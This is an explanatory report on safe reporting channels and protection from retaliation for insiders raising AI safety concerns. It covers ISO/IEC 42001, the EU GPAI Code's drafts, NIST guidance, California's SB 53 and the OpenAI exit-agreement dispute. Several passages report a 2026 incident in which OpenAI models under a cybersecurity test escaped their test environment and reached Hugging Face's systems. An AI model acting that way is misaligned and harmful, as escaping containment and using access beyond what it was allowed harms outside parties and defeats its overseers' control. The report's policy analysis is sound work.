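# Safe channels for raising AI safety concerns: reporting provisions in standards and protection from retaliation

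## What a safe reporting channel is and why AI developers are asked to have one

A safe reporting channel lets a person who learns of danger or misconduct inside an organisation tell someone who can act on it, and protects that person from punishment for doing so. Legislators, standards bodies and AI companies' employees have asked developers of advanced AI systems to set up such channels. Most of these demands came after the spring of 2024, when a dispute over exit contracts at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, became public. They now appear in ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard for AI, in the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the GPAI Code) and in a California statute, SB 53. A bill before the US Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA), would outlaw punishing AI workers who report.

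A reporting provision is a clause that requires a way for people to report concerns. It serves insiders, meaning anyone who learns of a safety problem through work for or with an AI developer. Insiders include employees, former staff, contractors and outside evaluators.

### The parts of a channel

A description of a reporting channel has to specify who may report, about what, to whom, and with what protection. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, has published general definitions for most of this, though they were not written with AI in mind. ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (ISO 37002, 2021) defines a whistleblower as someone who reports suspected or actual wrongdoing and reasonably believes, at the time, that the information is true. The belief is reasonable if it rests on what the person saw or knew and another person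 in the same circumstances would share it. A report based on an honest mistake therefore still counts as whistleblowing. The definition covers current, former and prospective staff, contractors, suppliers and investors.

ISO defines wrongdoing as any "action(s) or omission(s) that can cause harm". Its examples include breaking the law, gross negligence, breaches of the organisation's own policies and conduct that puts public safety at risk. The harm need not have happened yet. Under this definition, releasing a model without a test that the developer's own safety policy requires is reportable, even if no law requires the test.

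An internal channel takes reports to a manager, a hotline or the board within the organisation, and an external channel takes them to a regulator, a law enforcement body or a legislator. ISO's guidance deals mainly with how an organisation handles a report, in four steps: receiving it, assessing it, addressing it and concluding the case.

Reports also differ in how much the recipient knows about the sender:

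- In an open report the whistleblower makes no attempt to hide who they are.
- In a confidential report the recipient knows the name, and keeps it and any identifying detail from everyone who does not need it.
- In an anonymous report the recipient never learns the name.

Confidentiality depends on the recipient keeping the sender's identity secret. Anonymity avoids that dependence, but at least in AI, the details of a report can reveal who sent it. If only four people ran a test, a detailed report about that test is nearly enough to identify the sender.

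ISO uses the term "detrimental conduct" for retaliation over a report. Its examples include dismissal, demotion, blacklisting, poor performance ratings, isolation and revealing the whistleblower's identity. Threats also count, as does harm to relatives, supporters or someone the employer wrongly suspects of having reported. The definition also covers an organisation's failure to take reasonable care to prevent such harm. It excludes action over the whistleblower's own misconduct or performance, provided the action is unrelated to the report. Many disputes are about this exception. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026 and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three replied that they had never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

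OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy is an example of a reporting channel at an AI company. The January 2026 version lets employees, interns, agents and anyone else providing services to the company report misconduct or an "AI safety concern", meaning any good-faith worry that a model or product could harm customers, third parties or society (OpenAI, 2026). The recipients include managers, the legal and compliance teams, and an anonymous hotline, and staff may go to outside authorities without telling the company first. The company promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports with a reasonable belief. It investigates credible reports of misconduct, but it reviews safety concerns with subject experts and expressly does not regard that review as a formal investigation.

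### Personal reports, incident notifications and user complaints

People often use "reporting" for three very different activities: an insider raising a concern, a company notifying a regulator or the public of an incident, and a member of the public complaining that a product hurt them.

An incident in 2026 shows the difference between an insider's report and a company's notification. In July, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) complains that OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. This complaint is about company notification. Months earlier, according to a letter from twenty House Democrats that Constantin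 describes, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Those warnings were personal reports, and a rule on incident notification would not have covered them because no incident had happened yet.

Management writes an incident notification, so its contents depend on what management knows and is willing to admit. A personal report is most useful when management is itself the obstacle, but that is also when the person making it has the most to lose. A user who complains about dangerous advice from a chatbot has no job at stake and sees only the finished product. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study requested by the state's governor, accordingly treats whistleblower protection as a way to learn what developers do and proposes a separate system of "adverse event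 reporting" to track harm after a model's release.

### Standards, laws and company policies

A standard is a published set of practices that experts have agreed on. Following it is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes it binding, and ISO 37002 contains only guidelines. ISO defines a "requirement" as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory", so a company can fail to meet one without breaking any law.

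A law binds everyone within its scope, and a court or an agency can impose a penalty or order compensation. A company policy states what management intends to do, and management can rewrite it. In the United States, an internal policy creates no enforceable rights unless it explicitly grants them and the employment contract does not take them back, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. American technology companies typically employ people "at will", so management can dismiss them without giving a reason.

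Some texts fall between these types. The GPAI Code is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

### The argument from insiders' knowledge

The case for reporting channels at AI companies starts from the fact that staff know things about the risks that outsiders don't. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter by current and former AI company staff, argued that the companies know a great deal about their systems' abilities, safeguards and risks that outsiders don't, and that they had only weak duties to share this with governments and none to share it with civil society. A safety tester sees results before release, knows which reviews the company cut short, and may work with models that the public will never use, while a regulator mostly sees what the company chooses or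 has to submit.

Spelled out, the argument needs five premises, any of which could turn out to be false:

1. Insiders learn of serious safety problems before regulators and the public do.
2. Companies do not reliably pass this knowledge on by themselves.
3. Many of the feared harms break no existing law, so ordinary whistleblower protection does not cover a warning about them.
4. Fear keeps some insiders silent, and protection would bring some of them forward.
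5. Whoever receives the report can understand it and do something about it.

The claim that insiders know more is the best supported of the five, though the quality of the evidence is uneven. Bommasani and colleagues cite an index that scored 14 major developers on public transparency in 2024. The average was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about the measures against them. These scores measure how little outsiders could see, but they don't show that the undisclosed information was alarming. Evidence of that has to come from individual cases. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Grassley (2024) relayed a *Washington Post* report in which several employees said the company had "squeezed" safety testing of its model GPT-4o to meet a launch date in May 2024. The warnings before the Hugging Face breach are a stronger case because a failure followed. Both cases reached the public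 through press accounts and politicians' letters, without the underlying records.

Koch lists several incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 and says the company kept at least one of them quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. The example supports the premise that companies don't always pass on what they know, but it also suggests that outsiders can sometimes find out anyway. An insider may be the only possible source when a company skips a test, because a skipped test doesn't leave traces on a victim's machines as a break-in does.

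Bommasani and colleagues observe that many existing whistleblower protections cover only reports of violations of law, and that releasing a model against the company's own safety protocol may violate none. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether US federal law would have protected an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face breach and told a government body, because federal protections for private-sector workers cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing. Since 2024, lawmakers in California have begun to narrow this gap in protection with SB 53.

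The contracts described below are good evidence that AI companies gave insiders reasons to keep quiet. The claim that protection would lead more of them to speak up is a prediction, and the open letter contained no data to support it.

The last premise looks weakest. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites *The New York Times*, OpenAI's executives listened to the two employees and replied that the tests had to be done quickly so that the models could ship on time. If that account is right, the company's leaders received the information and changed nothing. Another internal channel to the same executives would have added little, though a channel to the board or a regulator might have helped.

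There are objections to the case for safe reporting channels. Safety judgements are often disputable, and OpenAI's policy notes that people can disagree about them in good faith, so a worried tester may be wrong. A report can also expose trade secrets, or details that help an attacker. The open letter's signatories accepted this, and asked only for freedom to raise concerns while "trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected". Someone might also prefer to close the information gap by other means, such as compulsory disclosure and outside testing, which do not depend on one person's courage. Bommasani and colleagues recommend using these alongside safe reporting. They reason that what a developer publishes about itself needs checking, and that insiders and independent testers can check it.

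### The exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years at OpenAI, working on governance and safety with a focus on forecasting. In April 2024 he announced on LessWrong, an online forum, that he had resigned. AIWI's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* gives a detailed timeline of what followed. On 11 May he wrote in a comment that he had refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise it. By refusing, he gave up equity that had made up about 85% of his family's net worth and that news outlets valued at $1.7 million to $2 million.

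Six days later the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in *Vox*. Departing employees who signed could never again criticise OpenAI in public or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. AIWI traces the practice back to about 2017 and cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. The ban on mentioning the agreement helps explain why outsiders had not heard of it.

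OpenAI backed down within a week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on 18 May and said he had not known about the equity clause. Gizmodo then reported on leaked documents that cast doubt on this, because he and other senior executives had apparently signed papers containing such terms. On 23 May the company told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it also removed the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork and released former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual. Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality duties he had accepted when he joined. OpenAI made these changes because of press coverage, and the law still allowed other AI companies to offer their staff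 similar contracts.

The open letter followed on 4 June 2024. It had thirteen signatories, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* they asked AI companies to:

- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop using equity to punish such criticism;
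- set up a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation;
- support a culture in which staff may raise such concerns openly, including in public;
- refrain from retaliating against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last request is the most far-reaching, but the signatories agreed that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it before going public. William Saunders, one of the signatories, told Business Insider (*Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC*, 2024) that the four principles grew out of the exit contracts and the firing of a colleague, Leopold Aschenbrenner. OpenAI responded by pointing to an anonymous hotline it had opened in April. That met part of the second request, but a hotline run by the company's own compliance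 staff falls far short of a process that reaches regulators and independent experts.

In July it emerged that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that polices US securities markets. Their law firm set out four alleged violations in KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

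- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep secret agreements that were themselves unlawful.
- Staff had to waive the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every such contract and to fine the company. All four allegations concern contract wording and rest on securities law. None is about a model being unsafe, which illustrates the legal gap criticized in the open letter a month earlier. The SEC would not confirm receiving a complaint, and AIWI found no public record of any action on it.

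Five senators wrote to Altman in July, and OpenAI answered, as NDTV reported, that it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual. Anthropic had used similar terms in its standard severance agreements. One of its co-founders wrote that the company had been removing them since June and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. OpenAI first published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. In its January 2026 revision, OpenAI (2026) repeated that current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

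## How standards and codes word the requirement

ISO/IEC 42001 and the GPAI Code both cover reporting concerns, but neither plainly requires protection from retaliation. In the ISO standard, the protection appears in guidance that a company may leave out without giving a reason. The Code's final text includes it in a list of examples, and readers disagree about whether the companies that signed have promised it.

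### ISO/IEC 42001: a required process, optional protection

ISO published the standard in 2023 with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology. The Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), has identical text. The standard describes a management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to set and pursue objectives. Its main clauses state duties using "shall". Annex A lists controls, which are measures for changing a risk, and Annex B gives guidance on each control, mostly using "should".

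Control A.3.3 is a single sentence, under which the organisation "shall define and put in place a process" for reporting "concerns about the organization's role with respect to an AI system" at any point in the system's life. A policy document alone would not be enough, because the organisation must also put the process in place. The system's life includes the months before release, when a safety tester is most likely to have something to report. "The organization's role" is vague, but it seems broad enough to cover a skipped test or a misleading safety claim. The control does not specify who may report, who receives the report or what happens next, and it does not mention reprisals.

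Guidance B.3.3 fills in some of this with eight functions that the reporting mechanism should fulfil.

| Item | The mechanism should | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| a | offer confidentiality, anonymity or both | A company can offer confidential reporting only |
| b | be open to employed and contracted people, and promoted to them | Former staff, and outside evaluators without a contract |
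| c | have qualified people running it | Whether they need to know law, personnel work or AI |
| d | give those people suitable powers to investigate and resolve | Whether they can delay a release |
| e | allow timely reporting and escalation to management | What to do when the concern is about management |
| f | protect both reporters and investigators effectively from reprisals | What counts as a reprisal, and what happens after one |
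| g | feed reports into the management system while keeping identities and business information confidential | What those reports should contain |
| h | provide a response within an appropriate time | The number of days |

Item f is the only part of B.3.3 that deals with retaliation. It usefully covers investigators, since a compliance officer who upholds a complaint against an executive may also need protection. But its only example of protection is letting people report anonymously and confidentially, and it gives no guidance for cases where someone works out who sent the report. B.3.3 refers to ISO 37002, the general whistleblowing guidelines, for further detail, and a note allows the company to use an existing reporting mechanism, such as an ethics hotline.

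How far a company has to follow any of this depends on its own risk assessment. Clause 6.1.3 sets out the procedure:

1. The company assesses its AI risks and chooses how to deal with them.
2. It works out which controls it needs, and compares them with Annex A to make sure it has not missed a necessary one.
3. It considers the guidance in Annex B.
4. It writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the necessary controls and justifies including or excluding each one.

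Annex A does not require organisations to use every control in it and lets them design their own. A company could therefore exclude A.3.3, for example because its risk assessment found the control unnecessary and no outside rule required it. The company would have to put that reason in writing, and a developer of advanced AI would find it hard to explain why nobody needs a way to report concerns.

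Leaving out the guidance is much easier. Under clause B.1, organisations "do not have to document or justify" which parts of Annex B they follow, so a company can adopt A.3.3 and leave out item f without explaining why. Clause 6.1.3 still obliges it to consider the guidance, but an auditor who asks for proof may get only a manager's assurance. Given the wording of clause B.1, it makes little difference that the standard labels Annex B "normative", a term that normally marks part of the standard proper rather than background reading.

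A company can still make item f binding on itself by copying it into its reporting procedure. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits to check conformity with the company's own requirements as well as the standard's, so an auditor can then record a reprisal as a failure to conform. Clause 10.2 requires the company to react to that failure and look for its cause.

Clause 8.1 also requires the company to monitor whether its controls are effective. The standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. Because the company writes the plan, a hotline that everyone is afraid to call still counts as effective if the planned result is "staff have access to a hotline".

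### The GPAI Code: signs of a "healthy risk culture"

The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted the chapter, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025.

Measure 8.3 contains two duties. Signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture", and they will take appropriate measures so that the people responsible for managing systemic risk approach it in a reasoned and balanced way. The measure then gives seven "examples of indicators" of such a culture:

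- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- The people who assess risk have enough independence, and the right incentives, to give an unbiased view.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff know the reporting channels, feel comfortable raising concerns and understand the framework.
- Staff actively use the internal channels, and the company acts appropriately on reports.
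- The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
- The company does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe.

"And/or" comes before the last item, so, read literally, a signatory could show a healthy risk culture through only some of these indicators.

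CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, read the measure this way in the month the Code came out. It wrote that providers are "expected to foster a healthy risk culture", and gave the yearly notice, internal challenge and non-retaliation as examples. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff from the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives a stronger reading. It says that signatories "commit not to retaliate" against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities, that they commit to the yearly notice, and that they are "required" to maintain channels for reporting concerns. Its footnotes quote the indicators on notice and retaliation in full, but introduce each quotation with "signatories commit to", where the Code has "examples of indicators".

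CSET's reading fits the text better. When the drafters wanted a definite list, in Measure 8.1 on responsibilities for risk, they wrote that a signatory is "presumed" to have fulfilled the measure if it does "all of the following", as appropriate to the risks of its models. Measure 8.3 has no such sentence. The Code's glossary also defines "including" as introducing a minimum set of items, and the drafters did not use that word for the seven indicators.

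Kodama and Chen's reading still has some support. A recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, states that signatories should read every measure in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. A company that fires someone for warning a regulator is hardly promoting a healthy risk culture, even if it does well on the other indicators. In a flagrant case, the two readings would probably lead to the same result, because the retaliation would be strong evidence that the company had broken the main duty.

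The two readings lead to different results in less flagrant cases. Suppose a signatory gives an engineer a poor review after she writes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. If non-retaliation is a commitment, the AI Office only has to show that the review was a reprisal. If it is an indicator, the AI Office has to show that the company failed to promote a healthy risk culture, and the company can cite its surveys, training and independent risk team in its defence. Similarly, missing a yearly notice would be a breach if the notice is a commitment, but might not matter if it is an indicator.

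The difference also matters because an employee who takes Kodama and Chen's guide at its word may believe the company has made a promise that its lawyers will say it never made. The guide does advise readers to consult a lawyer before reporting, and it says it does not replace the official text. The difference matters less for staff whose contracts fall under EU law, because Article 87 of the AI Act links them to the EU's Whistleblower Directive regardless of what the Code contains.

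### How the wording changed between drafts

Earlier drafts of the Code treated whistleblowing as a separate subject. The table compares the final text with two European Commission drafts, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025).

| | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the Code | Its own commitment, on whistleblowing protections | Its own commitment, on non-retaliation | Examples under Measure 8.3 |
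| Main promise | Set up channels and protect whistleblowers as the EU directive requires | Do not retaliate | Promote a healthy risk culture |
| Who has protection | People the directive covers, at signatories with more than 50 employees | "Any worker" who informs the AI Office or a national authority | "Any person" who gives authorities information from work for the signatory |
| Yearly notice | Awareness activities, such as training | The AI Office's mailbox for reports, if it has one | The company's whistleblower policy, as an example |
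| Possible measurements | Reports by type, response times, evidence of an anonymous channel | Survey results and use of channels, as signs of risk culture | Survey results and use of channels, as examples |

The second draft was the most specific. It restated the directive's main duties, including having an impartial person handle reports, acknowledging them within seven days and giving feedback within three months. It also proposed six "potential key performance indicators", nearly all of which an auditor could have checked. A company would document its whistleblower policy, describe how it told staff about it, run awareness activities at least once a year, provide an anonymous mechanism for concerns about its most capable models, record the reports it received by type, and record how long it took to respond and act.

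In the European Commission's third draft of the Code, the chairs explained why they had cut back the provision on retaliation. Some participants had worried that a summary of the directive might differ from the directive and create legal ambiguity. Others had pointed out that the directive's duties did not apply to providers with fewer than 50 employees. The chairs moved the summary into a proposed recital and wrote what they called a "modest" non-retaliation requirement for signatories of any size. They also dropped performance indicators from the whole Code. Some participants had thought the indicators for a neighbouring commitment, on responsibility for risk, were compulsory, which the chairs said they had never intended.

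The third draft's promise was narrow, covering only workers and only information given to authorities. But it was an explicit commitment, and the draft stated that the commitment's text defined the criteria for fulfilling it. By July, four months later, the drafters had removed the commitment and made non-retaliation the last of the seven examples. This change is the best evidence for CSET's reading.

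The final wording broadens "any worker" to "any person", provided the information came from work-related activities for the signatory, so it can cover contractors, former staff and outside evaluators. It also now names several forms of retaliation, including dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and a hostile work environment. Under the third draft, a signatory would have been presumed to satisfy the risk culture measure if it followed either a pair of general ISO risk standards or one part of the US government's AI risk framework. The final measure drops that presumption.

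In a statement accompanying the European Commission's final chapter, the chairs named whistleblower protection as a remaining legal gap. They recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated channel where AI whistleblowers could communicate anonymously.

### "Publishing or providing information"

The non-retaliation example covers a person "publishing or providing information" about systemic risks "to competent authorities". The wording is strange because people do not normally publish information to an authority.

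The sentence can be read in two ways. If "to competent authorities" modifies only "providing", the example also covers someone who makes information public, such as an engineer who posts unreleased test results on a blog. If it modifies both verbs, the example does not cover that engineer, and "publishing" adds almost nothing.

The final text added "publishing" to the third draft's "providing information", which suggests the new word was meant to have some effect. But the word order and the size of the change suggest a narrower reading, since general protection for going public would be a major change to make with one word and no conditions about trying an authority first. CSET's summary and Kodama and Chen's both describe the example as covering reports to authorities, and neither mentions publishing. The narrow reading is probably safer for anyone deciding what to do.

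A more practical problem is that the example does not mention reports made inside the company. It covers a company that demotes an engineer for writing to the AI Office, but not one that demotes her for telling her manager the same thing. The second demotion would still count against the company under the examples on surveys and internal channels. Most concerns presumably start with a manager, so the example leaves out the most common case.

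### NIST's suggestions and newer texts

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The framework lists outcomes an organisation should aim for, under four headings: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. A companion Playbook suggests actions for reaching each outcome.

None of the framework's outcomes mentions whistleblowers. The closest is Govern 4, which describes teams "committed to a culture that considers and communicates AI risk". Whistleblowing appears only in the Playbook, where NIST's *Govern* suggests policies that make it easier to report serious concerns about AI systems, and protections for insiders who report "perceived serious problems". The word "perceived" allows for honest mistakes, as does ISO's definition of a whistleblower. Neither suggestion specifies what the policies or protections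 should contain.

The Playbook also imposes no obligations. NIST calls it "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety" and invites organisations to borrow as many or as few suggestions as they like. The agency is revising the framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards.

A company that uses both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 might consult NIST's crosswalk, which matches the framework's outcomes to a final draft of the ISO standard. The crosswalk links the ISO guidance on reporting concerns to only one outcome, Manage 2.2, which is about mechanisms "to sustain the value of deployed AI systems". A reader who starts from the framework's passages on culture, in Govern 4, would therefore not find the ISO item on reprisals through the crosswalk. The crosswalk has no legal effect, but it suggests how marginal the subject was to this kind of standard.

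NIST's more recent work does not obviously change this. Its draft Cyber AI Profile applies the agency's cybersecurity framework to AI. According to *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the profile adds AI priorities to that framework and does not replace any existing frameworks for AI governance.

The more exacting wording of 2025 and 2026 is in legislation. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to provide "a reasonable internal process" through which certain employees can report anonymously, and to give whoever made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. "Reasonable" is open to argument, as "appropriate" is in the ISO guidance. The update requirement leaves less room for argument because it depends on whether the company sent an update each month.

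### One developer, two audits

A hypothetical developer shows what these differences mean in practice. It has 800 employees, has adopted ISO/IEC 42001, including control A.3.3, and has signed the GPAI Code. It hires an outside auditor to check it against A.3.3 and Measure 8.3.

The auditor would want to see documents, survey results and case records.

| Evidence | Use for A.3.3 | Use for Measure 8.3 |
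|---|---|---|
| Statement of applicability | Shows that the company adopted the control | None |
| Written reporting procedure | Shows that it defined a process | Background for the example on internal channels |
| A test message to the channel | Shows that the process is in place | Shows that the channel works |
| Dated notices to staff and contractors | Supports item b of the guidance | Supports the example on yearly notice |
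| Anonymous staff survey | Shows effectiveness, if the company planned to measure it this way | Supports the example on surveys |
| Case files with dates, findings and outcomes | Show that people follow the process | Show use of the channel and the company's response |
| Later pay, ratings and departures of people who reported | Test item f, if the company adopted it | Test non-retaliation, for reports to authorities |

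The Code makes this material somewhat easier for the auditor to obtain. Measure 10.1 in the European Commission's final chapter requires signatories to keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their systemic risk mitigation, so that they can show the AI Office how they follow the Code. The glossary defines that mitigation to include governance measures such as Measure 8.3. But a company can record that it has a channel without recording how many people used it or how long they waited for an answer.

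Suppose the developer's channel is an email address read by its general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. The company announces the address to everyone each January. In two years nobody has written to it, because the safety staff assume the general counsel will side with the executives.

This passes under A.3.3. The company has a written process, and the auditor's test message gets a reply. The company achieved its planned results, which were that the address would be available and staff would know about it. The case files contain no mistakes because nobody has had to investigate anything.

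The lack of reports is a bigger problem under Measure 8.3, because active use of internal channels is one of the seven examples. The company can point to others. Its chief executive talks about the safety framework at staff meetings, its risk team has its own budget, and it sent the yearly notice on time. It also has no record of retaliation, because nobody has reported anything. If "and/or" is read literally, the auditor has little basis for a finding against the company.

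Even a good survey result could mislead. Suppose 20 of a company's 800 employees test models for dangerous abilities, and only 5 of them would feel comfortable raising a concern. Of the other 780, who rarely see anything alarming, 702 would feel comfortable. The company can truthfully state that 88% of its staff (707 of 800) are comfortable raising concerns, although only 25% of the people most likely to have a concern are comfortable raising it.

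Breaking the results down by team would reveal this, but in a small team the answers can show who wrote them, as the details of a report can. Staff who realise this may answer less honestly. Checking for retaliation is difficult for a similar reason. To find out whether people received worse reviews after reporting, someone has to know who they were, and nobody does if the reports were truly anonymous.

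A determined auditor could learn more by interviewing people who left recently, since they have less to fear, and by comparing the channel's files with concerns raised elsewhere, in exit interviews, internal chat or the press. If two employees took a warning about testing straight to executives and the channel has no record of it, staff are bypassing the channel, and the auditor can ask them why. Neither A.3.3 nor Measure 8.3 requires these checks.

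### What would make such a clause testable

A clause is testable if two competent auditors with the same evidence would usually reach the same answer. Several features would bring the existing texts closer to that, and most of them have already appeared in a draft or a law:

- **Non-retaliation as a duty in its own right.** The third draft of the Code had this. One proven reprisal is then a breach, however good the company's culture looks otherwise.
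- **A list of who may report and who receives the report.** It should cover contractors, former staff and outside evaluators, and include at least one recipient outside the management chain. Otherwise a channel that leads only to the general counsel will pass.
- **Deadlines in days.** The European Commission's second draft repeated the directive's seven days and three months, and SB 53 has its monthly update.
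- **Records that an auditor can count.** The second draft proposed logging reports by type, with response times. Outcomes would be a useful addition.
- **A specified survey.** The clause would fix the questions and the frequency, require separate results for staff who do safety work, subject to a minimum group size, and state what the company must do if the results are poor.
- **Follow-up on people who reported.** Someone outside their management line would compare their reviews, pay and departures with those of similar colleagues over the next year or two.

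Companies have reasons to resist such detail. Participants in the Code's drafting complained about prescriptive commitments and paperwork that did little for safety, and some of these complaints are fair. A company can meet a seven-day deadline for acknowledging reports with an automatic email. A target for the number of reports would be worse than none, because a company could meet a low target by discouraging reports and a high one by counting complaints unrelated to safety. It makes more sense to require the company to record the number and explain it.

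Careful wording cannot as easily settle whether the company acted "appropriately" on a report. An auditor can check a date without knowing anything about AI. But to judge whether the company was right to close a report about a skipped test, the auditor needs help from someone who understands the test and does not answer to the managers who skipped it.

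## What legal force a standard's promise has

A standard creates duties for an organisation that adopts it, while whistleblower law gives people punished for reporting a legal claim against their employer. Suppose a developer adopts ISO/IEC 42001, copies the guidance on reprisals into its procedure, and then demotes a tester for reporting a skipped test. An auditor can record a failure to conform, but nothing in the standard gets the tester her old job back. A whistleblower law might, if her report meets the law's conditions for a protected disclosure. She can then bring a claim whether or not the developer adopted a standard.

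A voluntary promise can gain legal force if a contract or a law attaches consequences to breaking it. For AI developers, this happens mainly through contracts, laws against deception, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. Who can enforce the promise varies among these, but it is usually a customer or a public authority and seldom the person who reported the concern.

### Contracts and public statements

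A customer's contract may require the developer to hold ISO/IEC 42001 certification. If the developer then abandons its reporting process and loses the certificate, the customer can sue or end the contract. An employee who used the process is not a party to that contract and normally cannot enforce it. If her own employment contract includes the reporting policy, she is better protected, because retaliation then breaks a promise made to her. If it does not, courts in some US states, including California, may still treat a company's written policies as an implied contract, even if they grant no explicit rights. A clear disclaimer usually defeats such a claim.

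Public statements can also have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that this could cover a developer that conceals known dangers or makes claims about safeguards that prove inaccurate. A developer that advertises a safety test and then skips it therefore risks FTC action. A broken promise not to retaliate against staff would be harder for the FTC to act on, because it would have to show that the promise misled consumers.

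These rules apply mostly to misleading statements and to harm that has already happened. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. But Merken and Scarcella note that a developer that discovers alarming behaviour during testing may have no clear duty to tell the public if there is no data breach, investor impact or consumer harm.

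### The AI Act and the GPAI Code

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk. Signing the GPAI Code is one way for a provider to show that it does so. A provider that breaks a promise in the Code loses the evidence it was relying on, but it does not automatically breach the Act, because it may be able to show compliance by other means.

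The Code even affects companies that refused to sign it, such as Meta. In guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, the Commission expects these companies to explain how their own measures meet the Act's requirements, for instance by comparing them with an approved code. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information. The Commission's enforcement powers over these providers began in August 2026. Under Article 101 of the Act, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

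A fine does not help an employee who has lost her job. Her protection comes from the EU Whistleblowing Directive of 2019, which requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, a separate category that includes AI used in hiring and credit scoring, but did not propose delaying Article 87.

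An employee in the EU who reports a broken Code promise therefore needs to connect it to a duty under the Act. If a signatory skips a risk assessment that the Code requires, she can reasonably argue that the company has failed in its statutory duty to assess systemic risk. If the company only omits its yearly notice about whistleblower policy, the connection is much weaker, particularly if the notice is just an example of a healthy risk culture.

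### SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and turns a company's own promises into legal duties more directly than the AI Act does. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. A developer is large if it has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates.

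The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, when it reviews the results, how it uses outside assessors and how it makes sure staff follow the framework. A developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

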